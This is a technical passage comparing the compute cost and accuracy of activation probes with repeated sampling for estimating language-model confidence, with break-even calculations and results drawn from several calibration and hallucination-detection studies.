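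This difference matters mainly when a system uses confidence to decide whether to answer at all, since a chatbot that answers every question generates the answer anyway. Suppose a system passes a fifth of its questions to a stronger model. If it can identify them before answering, it avoids generating 200 unused answers for every 1,000 questions, or a million tokens if each answer is a 5,000-token trace. Yang and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a system must divide a fixed number of attempts among many questions. A score that requires a finished answer uses up some of those attempts before the system has decided how to divide them.

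Some probes also need their own prompt. Kale reads the early activations after an instruction of about 60 tokens that asks the model how likely it is to solve the problem. Processing those tokens takes about 10^12 operations with an 8-billion-weight model, three times as many as writing a 20-token answer. This adds little delay, because the model processes all 60 tokens in one forward pass. A probe that reads the activations at the last token of the ordinary question doesn't need this extra computation.

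### Do ten samples cost ten times as much?

Generating ten answers can take less than ten times as long as generating one, even though they contain about ten times as many tokens. To produce a token, a GPU has to read all of the model's weights from memory. A model with 8 billion weights of two bytes each takes up 16 gigabytes, which an H100 reads in about 5 milliseconds. The arithmetic for one token would take about 0.02 milliseconds at the chip's top speed. A GPU generating a single answer therefore spends most of its time waiting for memory, and it can use each reading of the weights to add a token to each of ten answers.

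Piskorz and colleagues measured the effect with Llama-2-7B on one H100, averaging over 100 time series.

| Samples drawn | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds | 1.59 | 1.62 | 1.71 | 1.83 | 2.35 | 3.28 |

Ten samples took 8% longer than one, and a hundred took about twice as long. These figures may understate how much additional samples usually increase the time. One sample took 1.59 seconds, long enough for about 47 forward passes, but a number with a handful of digits needs far fewer. Fixed overheads or surplus tokens probably account for much of that time. If one sample had taken 0.2 seconds, the additional 0.12 seconds for ten would have been a 60% increase.

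Parallel sampling can have low latency and still use a lot of compute. A busy service's GPUs are already occupied generating answers for many users at once, so drawing ten samples per question takes capacity away from other users. *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (2025) says that samples can be drawn in parallel if there is enough compute, whereas asking the model to reflect on its answer can't begin until the answer is finished. An interface can make that delay less disruptive by showing the answer first and the confidence a moment later.

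Sharing the prompt saves arithmetic as well as time. The model processes the prompt once, caches the intermediate results and uses them for all ten answers. With a prompt of P tokens and answers of A tokens each, ten answers take (P + 10A) / (P + A) times as many operations as one, not counting the operations in attention.

| Prompt | Each answer | Cost of ten answers relative to one, with a shared prompt |
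|---|---|---|
| 3,000 tokens | 20 tokens | 1.06 |
| 50 tokens | 20 tokens | 3.6 |
| 50 tokens | 5,000 tokens | 9.9 |

A system that answers short questions about long documents can therefore sample ten answers with little more compute than it needs for one. For a reasoning model with short prompts, sampling ten answers takes almost exactly ten times as much compute as sampling one.

The attention step can reduce this saving. *Hydragen* (2024) measured the speed of sampling many answers to a single prompt with vLLM, a widely used serving program. The rate fell from just under 5,000 tokens per second with a 1,024-token prompt to less than 500 with a 16,256-token one, because attention to the long prompt took longer. Hydragen's own method processes the shared part of the prompt for all the answers together, and it slowed down much less. *FlashInfer* (2025) reports that a similar technique consistently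 reduced latency for 4 to 32 parallel answers, a range that includes ten samples, and that the benefit levelled off for larger numbers. In *Read Once, Answer Many* (2026), which ran several different questions on one shared text, throughput was usually highest at 16 to 32 parallel streams.

Providers may not pass the saving on to customers. Some services charge more for sampling several answers, while others charge for the prompt only once. A developer who sends ten separate requests at full price pays ten times as much, even if the provider's computers do far less than ten times the work.

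Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *TrAC*, reused the model's reasoning as well as the prompt. After the model finishes reasoning, their software adds the words "The final answer is" and has the model write the answer again. A small classifier, trained on graded answers, uses features such as whether the two answers match and how probable the second one was. This added only 2% to the measured latency because the model doesn't repeat the reasoning. The sampling baseline in the same experiments used eight complete traces.

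### The break-even number

*Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) describes its alternative to sampling as moving the computational burden from use to training. The same is true of most probes, and the burden at training time can be large. The break-even number is the number of questions after which a probe has saved as much sampling as its labels required:

break-even number = answers generated for labels / extra answers saved per question.

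If the answers generated for labels are about as long as those the probe replaces, answer length doesn't affect the break-even point. Grading one answer to each of 1,000 questions requires 1,000 generated answers, so a probe that replaces ten samples per question breaks even after 100 questions. If the system would have shown one of the ten samples as its answer, it still has to generate that one, so the probe saves only nine and breaks even after about 111 questions.

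The table also includes a case where the probe replaces only two extra answers, because some of the better sampling methods need no more than two.

| Labels | Answers generated | Break-even, ten answers saved | Break-even, two answers saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 questions, one graded answer each | 1,000 | 100 | 500 |
| 1,000 semantic-entropy labels, 11 answers each | 11,000 | 1,100 | 5,500 |
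| 7,473 questions, 10 answers each | 74,730 | 7,473 | 37,365 |
| 20,000 questions, 21 answers each | 420,000 | 42,000 | 210,000 |
| 7,473 questions, 100 answers each | 747,300 | 74,730 | 373,650 |

The rows with 7,473 questions match the training sets that Yang and colleagues used for trivia and for school mathematics. Cutting the number of answers per label from 100 to 10 also cuts the break-even number of questions to a tenth, and it seemed to do little harm to their probes.

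The 20,000-question row corresponds to *SpanUQ* (2026), which trains a probe to find uncertain claims within longer answers. For each prompt, Qwen3-14B generated one greedy answer and 20 random ones. A language model then judged whether each random answer supported or contradicted each claim in the greedy one. The training set has about 256,000 claims, so this required roughly 5 million judgments. The table omits the compute for these judgments, which could easily exceed the compute for generating the answers.

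The time needed to break even depends on how many questions a service receives. At 10,000 questions a day, a service would break even on even the 747,300 answers in the last row in about a week. A hospital department with 500 questions a year would break even on 1,000 single answers in about ten weeks, but would need more than two years for 1,000 semantic-entropy labels. The calculation also has to include the labelled examples used to choose a layer, calibrate the probe and test it. If those add 500 single answers, the first break-even number rises from 100 to 150. The calculation also assumes that the probe is accurate enough to replace the samples and that the developer doesn't have to refit it before reaching the break-even number.

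The break-even number can differ when measured in time instead of samples, because software can generate labels in large batches ahead of time. For one range of values, Piskorz and colleagues drew 100 samples for each of about 33,600 series. If the probe saves ten samples per question, the break-even number is 336,000 questions. But generating the data took no more than ten hours, and fitting a probe took no more than four. Drawing ten samples for a single question took about 1.7 seconds longer than running the probe, so 14 hours equals the time saved on about 30,000 questions handled one at a time. This comparison is approximate because label generation may have used several GPUs at once.

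### When grading costs more than generating

The formula so far counts only generated answers, as if grading were free. That's a fair approximation when a program can compare each answer with a key. If a person has to grade the answers, the prices of both steps matter. For L labelled questions with k answers each, where an answer costs c, grading one question costs g, and the probe saves s answers per question, the formula becomes

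break-even number = L(kc + g) / (sc).

Grading is the larger expense whenever g is greater than kc. Suppose generating a million tokens costs $1, including the prompt, so a 20-token answer costs $0.00002 and a 5,000-token trace costs $0.005. Suppose also that grading an answer costs $0.01 with an automated grader, $0.50 with an ordinary reader, and $5 with a specialist who spends five minutes on it at $60 an hour. These prices give the following results for 1,000 single answers and ten samples saved per question.

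| Who grades | Cost of 1,000 grades | Break-even, short answers | Break-even, reasoning traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program with an answer key | About $0 | 100 | 100 |
| A language model | $10 | 50,100 | 300 |
| An ordinary reader | $500 | 2.5 million | 10,100 |
| A specialist | $5,000 | 25 million | 100,100 |

Generating the 1,000 short answers costs two cents, so the specialist's time accounts for almost all of the probe's cost. Sampling ten short answers costs a fiftieth of a cent per question, so the probe would need 25 million questions to recover $5,000. With reasoning traces, ten samples cost five cents, and the probe breaks even after 100,000 questions. A more expensive model also lowers the break-even number. At $20 per million tokens, the probe for short answers would break even after about 1.25 million questions.

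Expected-accuracy labels can make generation a large part of the total cost, because a hundred reasoning traces per question cost $0.50, as much as one grade from the ordinary reader. Grading several distinct answers per question would raise the grading cost too.

Sampling may also need some of the same labels. To turn response consistency into a calibrated probability, a developer might have a specialist grade 100 questions at $5 each and sample ten traces for each question, for a total of $505. The probe costs $5,005, which is $4,500 more, so its break-even number falls from 100,100 questions to 90,000. Reducing the probe's training set to 200 labelled examples would lower the break-even number more, to about 20,000 questions, even without counting the cost of the sampling method's labels.

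When grading requires an expensive specialist, the compute saved by using a probe for short answers may not cover the specialist's fee. A developer might still want a probe because it responds faster or gives better estimates.

### Answers that already exist

A service that has been running for some time may have thousands of logged answers. It has already generated them, so they add nothing to the numerator of the break-even formula. If the service also has an answer key, a probe trained on these answers could save compute almost from its first question. Without a key, grading the answers still takes the most resources.

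Most logs contain only text, however, so the developer has to obtain the activations. For a probe that reads only the question, the model has to process the prompt again but doesn't have to generate anything. For a probe that reads the finished answer, the model has to process the answer too. Processing the answer takes about as many operations as generating it did, but much less time, because the model can process all the tokens of an existing text at once. If the service saves the activations while it answers users' questions, the model doesn't have to process the text again.

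A service that already samples ten answers per question can compute semantic-entropy labels from its logs, without generating new answers or grading any. It generates the 11,000 answers counted in the earlier table in normal operation, so the break-even number of questions for a probe trained on these labels is close to zero.

### Fitting probes and storing activations

Fitting a linear probe takes very little arithmetic. Each training example takes about 16,000 operations per pass, roughly half to compute the prediction and half to update the weights. Yang and colleagues trained theirs for 100 passes. With 7,473 questions, that comes to about 1.2 × 10^10 operations, fewer than an 8-billion-weight model needs to generate one token.

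Developers usually fit many probes before they choose one. Yang and colleagues searched over 13 learning rates and several values of five other settings, which allow 2,496 combinations. They also tried separate probes on each layer before choosing to average the layers. Even fitting every combination on all 37 layers of Qwen3-8B would take about as many operations as generating 16,000 short answers, or about 2% of the 747,300 answers used to make the labels that took the most compute. A search over layers therefore takes little compute, and its larger requirements are labels and storage.

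Each layer of Qwen3-8B produces 4,096 numbers per token, which take up about 8 kilobytes at two bytes each. Saving all 37 layers for the last token of a question takes about 300 kilobytes, so 7,473 questions take up 2.3 gigabytes, which fits easily on a laptop. Yang and colleagues extracted the activations, stored them and fitted their probes on a single GPU with 20 gigabytes of memory. Kale saved only every eighth layer, which reduces storage to about 33 kilobytes per question for Llama-3.1-8B.

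Saving the activations from every layer for every token of a 5,000-token trace takes 1.5 gigabytes, so a thousand such traces would take 1.5 terabytes. Averaging the activations over the tokens within each layer, as ACUTE does, reduces this to 300 kilobytes per trace. The software can keep a running total as the model generates, so it never has to store the activations for every token.

Joining all the layers into one input also creates a long vector. Subramani and colleagues give the example of a model with 50 layers and 4,000 activations per layer, and consider the resulting 200,000 inputs infeasible for their estimators. A vector of that length is easy to store, since it takes only 400 kilobytes. Linear probes can also handle it, as Sun and colleagues showed with vectors of up to 663,552 numbers.

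### Who can read the activations

Most people who use a closed model can't build a probe on it, because they receive its text but not its activations. Kale could measure only verbalized confidence for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and had to run the probe experiments on open models. The compute a probe might save matters to these users only if they switch to an open model or the provider offers a confidence estimate.

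Providers are in a much better position. Subramani and colleagues point out that a model's developer always has access to its internals, and argue that competition for users' trust gives companies a reason to use them. A provider could fit one probe, run it on every answer and return a single number. The same labelled examples would serve all its customers, so even a break-even number in the millions might be no obstacle. But the customers' questions would be more varied than those in most experiments, and the labelled examples would have to be equally varied.

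A user of a closed model can also run its output through a small local model and probe that model's activations, an option that *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* considers. Generating the original answer still accounts for most of the time and cost, but the user has to supply hardware for the small model. An 8-billion-weight model needs about 8 × 10^13 operations to process a 5,000-token trace, as many as it would need to generate one. This is a lot of compute for a probe, but much less than sampling ten more traces from a larger model would take.

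The local model's activations can't show what happened inside the closed model, so the probe can use only what it detects in the question and the answer. Kapoor and colleagues' results with text embeddings from a separate model suggest that this may be enough to be useful. The user still needs graded answers from the closed model to train the probe.

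## Accuracy of probes and sampling compared at known cost

The break-even numbers above assume that a probe can replace either ten sampled answers or two. In practice, some probes match the accuracy of more than twenty sampled answers, and others match that of fewer than five. The number depends on the questions, the metric, and whether the sampling method also uses labels.

### The equivalent sample count

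A probe's equivalent sample count is the number of sampled answers a sampling method needs to match the probe's accuracy. Suppose a probe has a Brier score of 0.110, while response consistency scores 0.112 with ten answers and 0.105 with twenty. The probe's equivalent sample count is then between ten and twenty.

This count can replace the fixed ten in the break-even formula. A probe whose labels took 74,730 generated answers breaks even after about 7,500 questions if it substitutes for ten sampled answers per question, or after about 25,000 if it substitutes for three.

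A probe's count can differ between metrics. One that gives well-calibrated probabilities but ranks questions poorly might match thirty sampled answers by Brier score and two by AUROC. Sampling can't correct errors that the model repeats every time, so its score eventually levels off. A good probe may score better than that level, in which case its count is infinite.

### Probes against response consistency

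Yang and colleagues report Brier scores, measured against expected accuracy, for linear probes and response consistency on the same test questions. The table shows the scores for both methods on four of their seven datasets.

| Brier score (Yang and colleagues) | Probe | 5 answers | 10 answers | 20 answers | Equivalent sample count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, Olmo-3-7B | 0.1101 | 0.1228 | 0.1121 | 0.1046 | 10 to 20 |
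| TriviaQA, Qwen3-8B | 0.1163 | 0.1433 | 0.1301 | 0.1239 | Over 20 |
| TriviaQA, gpt-oss-20b | 0.1027 | 0.1274 | 0.1382 | 0.1406 | Over 20 |
| SimpleQA, Olmo-3-7B | 0.0130 | 0.1605 | 0.1297 | 0.1141 | Over 20 |
| SimpleQA, Qwen3-8B | 0.0306 | 0.2016 | 0.1657 | 0.1521 | Over 20 |
| SimpleQA, gpt-oss-20b | 0.0264 | 0.0912 | 0.0624 | 0.0520 | Over 20 |
| GSM8K, Olmo-3-7B | 0.0364 | 0.0290 | 0.0272 | 0.0264 | Under 5 |
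| GSM8K, Qwen3-8B | 0.0377 | 0.0255 | 0.0241 | 0.0237 | Under 5 |
| GSM8K, gpt-oss-20b | 0.0291 | 0.0210 | 0.0202 | 0.0188 | Under 5 |
| MATH-500, Olmo-3-7B | 0.0373 | 0.0373 | 0.0383 | 0.0350 | 5 to 20 |
| MATH-500, Qwen3-8B | 0.0471 | 0.0336 | 0.0304 | 0.0276 | Under 5 |
| MATH-500, gpt-oss-20b | 0.0216 | 0.0553 | 0.0554 | 0.0593 | Over 20 |

The probes did best on factual questions and worst on school mathematics, where sampling five answers beat the probe for all three models. Results were mixed on the remaining datasets (AIME, MMLU and GPQA). For gpt-oss-20b, sampling five answers beat the probe on all three, but for Olmo-3-7B the probe beat sampling twenty answers on MMLU and GPQA. Across all 21 pairings of model and dataset, the probe beat sampling twenty answers in nine pairings and lost to sampling five answers in seven.

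Random error in a sampling score falls roughly in proportion to 1/k, where k is the number of answers. Based on that rule and the TriviaQA scores for ten and twenty answers, the Olmo-3-7B probe is about as accurate as sampling 12 answers. For Qwen3-8B, the same rule has consistency levelling off at about 0.118, slightly worse than the probe's 0.116, so no number of answers would match the probe. Both results are uncertain because, if each method's squared errors have a standard deviation of about 0.15, the difference between two methods on a test set of 1,000 questions has a margin of error of roughly ±0.01. Neither probe is clearly better or worse than sampling twenty answers.

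When Yang and colleagues made labels from ten answers per question, the Olmo-3-7B probe scored 0.1117 on TriviaQA. That is about as accurate as sampling ten answers per question, so the probe would break even after about 7,500 questions. The GSM8K probes needed just as many generated answers for their labels, but each was less accurate than sampling five answers per question, so they would need at least 15,000 questions to break even. A developer working with GSM8K questions could get better estimates from the start by sampling five answers to each.

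One of the probe's wins probably comes from a fault in the sampling baseline. If a problem has a single right answer and the software matches equivalent answers correctly, the most common answer is at least as common as the right one. Apart from random error, consistency then lies between expected accuracy μ and 1, so it differs from μ by at most 1 − μ. On MATH-500, gpt-oss-20b has a mean expected accuracy of 95.7%, which limits the Brier score to about 0.046 with twenty answers. The reported score is 0.059, and it got worse with more answers. The software may have counted equivalent answers, such as 1/2 and 0.5, as different. The same problem could explain why this model's consistency scores also got worse with more answers on TriviaQA.

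### What recalibration could change

The probes in this comparison learned from thousands of labels, while response consistency used none. Raw consistency tends to be too high, and labels could correct that. Part of the probes' lead may therefore come from the labels rather than the activations.

Yang and colleagues applied such a correction to verbalized confidence and P(True), but not to response consistency. They used isotonic regression, which fits a rising step-shaped curve from raw scores to observed accuracy. For Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA, it cut the Brier score of P(True) from 0.325 to 0.148.

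Removing a constant bias of b from an estimate lowers its mean squared error by b², which gives a rough idea of how much bias in the sampling estimates would explain the probes' lead. On TriviaQA, the Qwen3-8B probe's error is 0.0076 lower than that of sampling twenty answers, so a bias of 0.087 would account for the whole difference. The model's mean expected accuracy there is 60%, so its consistency would have to average about 69%, which is quite possible for a model that repeats some of its mistakes. For gpt-oss-20b, the probe's error is 0.025 lower than that of sampling five answers, and the bias would have to be about 0.16.

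Recalibration doesn't always close the gap. For Olmo-3-7B on TriviaQA, recalibrated verbalized confidence had a calibration error of 0.038, close to the probe's 0.031, but its Brier score was still 0.184, compared with the probe's 0.110. The probe was much better at separating easy questions from hard ones, and fitting a rising curve to the verbalized confidence can't fix that difference.

SimpleQA is the extreme case, because the three models answer only 2 to 4% of its questions correctly. Always reporting a model's average accuracy a therefore gives a low Brier score, at most a(1 − a). This bound is 0.019 for Olmo-3-7B, 0.030 for Qwen3-8B and 0.037 for gpt-oss-20b, far better than the scores of consistency with twenty answers. The Qwen3-8B probe scored 0.031, slightly worse than the bound for that model.

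Rank correlations confirm that the SimpleQA probes learned little about individual questions. A rank correlation of 1 means the confidence estimates order the questions exactly by expected accuracy, and 0 means no relationship. The probes had correlations of 0.16, 0.03 and 0.16 on SimpleQA, compared with 0.63 to 0.64 on TriviaQA. Ties among the many questions that a model never gets right limit how high the correlation can go, but verbalized confidence from gpt-oss-20b still reached 0.33. An equivalent sample count of "over 20" on SimpleQA therefore mostly reflects the probes having learned that the questions are hard, which a developer could learn from a few hundred graded answers without fitting a probe.

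### Language models as judges

The role of recalibration is easier to see in a study of a different task, because the study reports calibration and ranking on the same test set. Companies often use a language model as a judge to decide which of two responses to a prompt is better. Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Judges*, trained linear probes to predict whether a judge's verdict is right. Each probe reads the last token's activations at a middle layer, after the judge has written its reasoning and verdict. The training set had 4,000 labelled verdicts, half about objective correctness and half about human preferences.

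The table shows results on JudgeBench, a set of 620 pairs of right and wrong responses. The J1 judges are versions of the Llama and Qwen models with extra training for judging. "Ten verdicts" means response consistency with ten samples.

| Judge (Radharapu and colleagues) | Calibration error, probe | Calibration error, ten verdicts | AUROC, probe | AUROC, semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.119 | 0.171 | 0.524 | 0.547 |
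| Llama 70B | 0.077 | 0.224 | 0.581 | 0.581 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.059 | 0.198 | 0.712 | 0.656 |
| J1 Llama 8B | 0.135 | 0.259 | 0.554 | 0.542 |
| J1 Llama 70B | 0.074 | 0.182 | 0.632 | 0.606 |
| J1 Qwen 32B | 0.048 | 0.105 | 0.691 | 0.669 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.126 | 0.100 | 0.620 | 0.644 |

The probes had much lower calibration error for six of the seven judges, but they ranked verdicts only slightly better than semantic entropy. Their AUROC averaged 0.616, against 0.607 for semantic entropy, a negligible difference with 620 test pairs. For the plain Llama 8B judge, the probe barely separated right verdicts from wrong ones. These results are what we would expect if most of the probes' advantage came from using labels to set the level of confidence. Recalibrating the sampling score might have removed much of that advantage.

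Radharapu and colleagues tried between 5 and 30 verdicts and found that the uncorrected scores were best calibrated at ten for most models. Larger numbers tended to make the judges overconfident, so for many of these probes, no number of sampled verdicts would match their calibration error.

The paper reports a compute saving of about tenfold, because the probe needs one verdict where consistency needs ten. A judge has to produce one verdict in any case, so the probe saves nine per judgement. If the right answers for the 4,000 training verdicts are already known, about 450 judgements save as much compute as generating those verdicts used, not counting the labels used to choose a layer. The probe is a good choice for a developer who wants calibrated probabilities and already has the labels. The choice is less clear for a developer who only wants to send the least certain verdicts to a person,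 since semantic entropy needs no labels and ranks verdicts about as well.

On RewardBench, the probes were worse calibrated than ten sampled verdicts for five of the six judges in the table other than GPT-OSS-20B. Judges are right more often on RewardBench (86% on average, against 67% on JudgeBench), and the probes underestimated how often they were right.

### Predicting numbers

Language models can also forecast the next value in a series of numbers, and repeated sampling is the usual way to get an average forecast or a range. Piskorz and colleagues trained a probe to predict the mean of the values that Llama-2-7B would generate. They scored the probe's forecast and the average of N sampled forecasts against the true next value. The probe was more accurate for every N up to about 20 to 25.

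This is one of the clearest equivalent sample counts in the literature, but the practical difference is smaller than the count suggests. The probe's mean squared error was 0.0562, and the model's own average forecast, from 100 samples, had an error of 0.0555. The random part of the error falls in proportion to 1/N, so these figures imply an error of about 0.075 for one sample and 0.057 for ten, which is only about 2% worse than the probe. For a developer who would be satisfied with ten samples, the probe therefore saves at most ten samples per question. For one who needs the accuracy of 20 to 25 samples, the break-even number falls from the earlier 336,000 questions to about 150,000.

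Piskorz and colleagues also trained probes to predict a range of likely outputs. Intervals meant to contain 90% of the model's samples contained between 90.5% and 91.3% of them, depending on the scale of the numbers. By comparison, the range from the lowest to the highest of k random draws covers an average of (k − 1)/(k + 1) of a continuous distribution, which is 82% for ten draws, 90% for 19 and 95% for 39. These intervals describe the model's likely outputs, which can be consistently wrong about the future.

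The equivalent sample count also depends on the probe's design. The paper's probe first predicts the number's order of magnitude and then its value on that scale. An ordinary neural network given the same activations had about 50% more squared error in predicting the model's mean.

### Long answers

Sampling is harder to use when an answer makes many claims. A second answer to the same prompt may not mention a date or citation given in the first, which leaves nothing to compare it with. Token probabilities also become less informative. *Learning Auxiliary Tasks Improves Reference-Free Hallucination Detection in Open-Domain Long-Form Generation* reports that output probability and entropy alone couldn't reliably separate true from false content in such answers.

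Obeso and colleagues tested linear probes on individual tokens in long answers, as well as on trivia and mathematics. They compared the probes with a version of semantic entropy and with token entropy. Token entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, and computing it requires no extra generation.

| AUROC (Obeso and colleagues) | Probe, 8B | Semantic entropy, 8B | Token entropy, 8B | Probe, 70B | Semantic entropy, 70B | Token entropy, 70B |
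|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long answers) | 0.854 | 0.719 | 0.742 | 0.867 | 0.714 | 0.712 |
| HealthBench (long medical answers) | 0.856 | 0.654 | 0.665 | 0.873 | 0.604 | 0.647 |
| TriviaQA | 0.918 | 0.910 | 0.938 | 0.948 | 0.810 | 0.842 |
| MATH | 0.845 | 0.852 | 0.782 | 0.864 | 0.793 | 0.689 |

In long answers, the probes' AUROC was at least 0.11 higher than that of semantic entropy or token entropy. Semantic entropy needed extra samples but did not clearly improve on token entropy. Recalibration wouldn't close the gap in AUROC, so the probes must be better at separating real details from fabricated ones. At a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of real entities in LongFact answers, the probe for the 70B model caught 65% of the fabricated ones, while semantic entropy caught 39%.

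The short-answer results are closer. For the 8B model, token entropy beat the linear probe on TriviaQA, and semantic entropy slightly beat it on MATH. Training LoRA adapters along with the probe gave the highest AUROC in all eight comparisons, but the adapters change the language model and can alter its answers.

Even the best of these detectors has limited practical use so far. Obeso and colleagues tested a system on short factual questions, having it stop and decline to answer whenever a token's score passed a threshold. Meaningfully reducing wrong answers meant losing about half of the right ones.

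Han, Band and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation*, probe whole claims instead of tokens. A second language model splits the finished answer into single claims, and a probe reads the activations for each claim, either from the model that wrote the answer or from a smaller model. An automatic fact-checker supplies the training labels. They report that the method, using one sample, performs comparably to methods that draw many. It still needs much more compute per question than a linear probe running as the model writes, because one model has to split every answer into claims and another has to process each claim.

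### Asking a reasoning model how sure it is

Without labels or extra answers, verbalized confidence for gpt-oss-20b had a lower Brier score than the probe on five of Yang and colleagues' seven datasets, all except TriviaQA and SimpleQA. After isotonic regression, verbalized confidence beat the probe on six datasets and tied on MATH-500. On TriviaQA, the recalibrated version scored 0.081, against 0.103 for the probe and 0.127 for the best consistency score. On GPQA, it scored 0.090, against 0.146 for the probe and 0.101 for twenty sampled answers. Twenty answers were still better on GSM8K, AIME and MMLU.

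Verbalized confidence takes about as much compute as a full answer, because the model reasons before stating its confidence. This is much less than ten samples take but far more than a probe takes. The method suits a system that has enough compute for one extra answer per question and has either few labels or no access to activations.

The same request worked badly with the other two models. Qwen3-8B, run without its reasoning mode, scored 0.467 on SimpleQA and 0.409 on AIME. Random numbers between 0 and 1 would have scored better, at 0.311 and 0.280. Adding three example questions to the prompt slightly improved Qwen3-8B's score on GSM8K but worsened it on TriviaQA. A model's general ability doesn't guarantee that its stated confidence is useful, so developers have to check that confidence on graded answers.

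Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, asked whether one longer pass could replace several short answers. They used a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek on 270 questions, mostly fact retrieval and mathematics. In one condition, the model reasoned for a set number of tokens and then gave an answer and a confidence. If its reasoning was about to end early, the software added "Wait" to extend it. In the other condition, the model gave ten answers without reasoning, and the researchers computed the semantic entropy of those answers.

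| Method (Podolak and Verma) | Average tokens | Share of answers right | AUROC, all questions | AUROC, facts | AUROC, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized confidence, no reasoning | 15 | 39% | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| Verbalized confidence, 200 tokens of reasoning | 223 | 55% | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| Semantic entropy, ten answers | 218 | 37% | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

When each method used about 220 tokens, semantic entropy ranked answers better overall than verbalized confidence. The two were close on factual questions, so one long pass can replace ten samples for recalling facts. In mathematics, verbalized confidence needed about 3,500 tokens of reasoning to come near semantic entropy, some fifteen times as many as the ten short answers used.

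Reasoning also improves the answers, an improvement that AUROC does not measure. On the mathematics questions, the most common of the ten short answers was right 25% of the time, compared with 56% for the answer given after 200 tokens of reasoning. The two confidence estimates were therefore for different answers. A user would usually prefer the better answer, even with a slightly worse confidence estimate. However, the model can generate the ten short answers in parallel.

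Podolak and Verma conclude that the model has no internal confidence it can simply read out and must explore alternatives first. A separate model given only the reasoning could reconstruct similar confidence scores, which supports this view. Yang and colleagues' probes, though used on other models, ranked TriviaQA questions well using activations from before any reasoning or answer. These probe results suggest the narrower conclusion that a model's activations can contain information about confidence even when the model fails to state it.

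### Why the task matters

A probe that uses only the question works best when the model's processing of the question largely determines whether it will answer correctly, as is often the case when it recalls a fact. Once the model has processed "What is the capital of Australia?", its activations may already reflect whether it has a strong association with one city. *FacLens* (2025) relies on this by applying a probe to a model's hidden representation of a factual question to predict whether the answer will be wrong.

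A calculation can go wrong at any step. If a solution has 20 steps and the model has a 1% chance of error at each one, it gets the whole solution right about 82% of the time. To predict that figure from the question, a probe would need some indication of how many steps the solution will take and how reliable each one is. Sampling runs the whole calculation several times and compares the results, so it doesn't have to predict either.

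Agreement among samples is also better evidence of correctness in a calculation, because different slips usually lead to different wrong numbers and the right answer tends to be the most common one. In the 20-step example, response consistency would settle at about 0.82, the model's expected accuracy, without any labels. But a model that has learned that Sydney is Australia's capital makes the same mistake every time, so consistency rises to 1. Sampling is therefore most reliable for slips, which are the errors hardest to predict with a question-only probe. The results on TriviaQA and GSM8K fit this explanation.

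On MATH-500, the probes for Olmo-3-7B and Qwen3-8B had rank correlations of 0.65 and 0.71, slightly higher than on TriviaQA, but on GSM8K they had only 0.46 and 0.41. One likely reason is that MATH-500 mixes easy and very hard problems, and a probe can recognize a hard problem without predicting the particular mistake. Most GSM8K problems are easy for these models, so the probe has fewer differences in difficulty to detect. Even on MATH-500, estimates from five sampled answers had a better Brier score than the Qwen3-8B probe, so recognizing hard problems wasn't enough to replace sampling.

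A probe can also read the activations after the model has finished the calculation, when any error has already happened. Obeso and colleagues did this on MATH, using linear probes trained to detect fabricated entities, not mathematical errors. The probes matched semantic entropy for the 8B model and beat it for the 70B model. For systems that write out the whole calculation anyway, probing afterwards is the more promising substitute for sampling.

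## What a change of questions or model does to the cost

The break-even calculations assume that a probe stays as accurate in use as it was in testing. Most of the probes compared so far were tested on questions from the same dataset as their training questions. Users of a real service will ask other kinds of questions, and its developer will eventually replace the model.

### What a probe can learn instead of error

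Suppose a developer trains a probe on 500 questions about films, of which the model gets 80% right, and 500 about chemistry, of which it gets 30% right. A probe that detects only the topic has an AUROC of 0.75 on more questions about these topics. Its AUROC falls to about 0.5 on history questions, because they all share one topic. The developer can't see this drop in the test score, because the test questions cover only films and chemistry.

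A probe can also learn the average accuracy of its training set. In the formula p = σ(w·h + b), the bias b sets the general level of confidence. If the model gets nearly every training question wrong, a very negative b gives a low loss even when the weights w don't help separate right answers from wrong ones. The probe then assigns low confidence to easy questions too.

Raw sampling scores have no fitted weights, but a threshold on them can still go out of date. Requiring nine of ten samples to agree may let through few errors in school mathematics but many in subjects where the model repeats the same wrong answer.

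How well a probe transfers to new datasets seems to depend on the model. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) moved correctness probes between three datasets without refitting them and compared their accuracy with that of always guessing the more common label. For a Llama model, the probes beat that baseline by 18.9 percentage points on their training dataset and by 15.2 on the others. For a Gemma model, the transferred probes did worse than the baseline on average. For a Qwen model, the probes barely beat the baseline even on their training datasets.

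### Transfer between seven datasets

Yang and colleagues tested each of their probes on all seven datasets. The table gives some of the Brier scores and the model's average accuracy on the two datasets involved.

| Model, training set and test set (Yang and colleagues) | Average accuracy, training and test | Transferred probe | Probe trained on the test dataset | Random guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
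| Olmo-3-7B, MATH to GSM8K | 90%, 93% | 0.0382 | 0.0364 | 0.3119 |
| Olmo-3-7B, TriviaQA to GSM8K | 49%, 93% | 0.1377 | 0.0364 | 0.3119 |
| Olmo-3-7B, SimpleQA to TriviaQA | 2%, 49% | 0.3337 | 0.1101 | 0.2745 |
| gpt-oss-20b, TriviaQA to GSM8K | 65%, 96% | 0.0273 | 0.0291 | 0.3195 |
| gpt-oss-20b, SimpleQA to GSM8K | 4%, 96% | 0.8525 | 0.0291 | 0.3195 |
| gpt-oss-20b, GSM8K to SimpleQA | 96%, 4% | 0.8625 | 0.0264 | 0.3010 |

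The gpt-oss-20b probe trained on SimpleQA did far worse on GSM8K than random guesses would have. Its poor score comes almost entirely from having learned the model's average accuracy on SimpleQA, which was 3.9%. Reporting 3.9% for every GSM8K question would have scored about 0.87. The same probe did worse than random guesses on all six other datasets.

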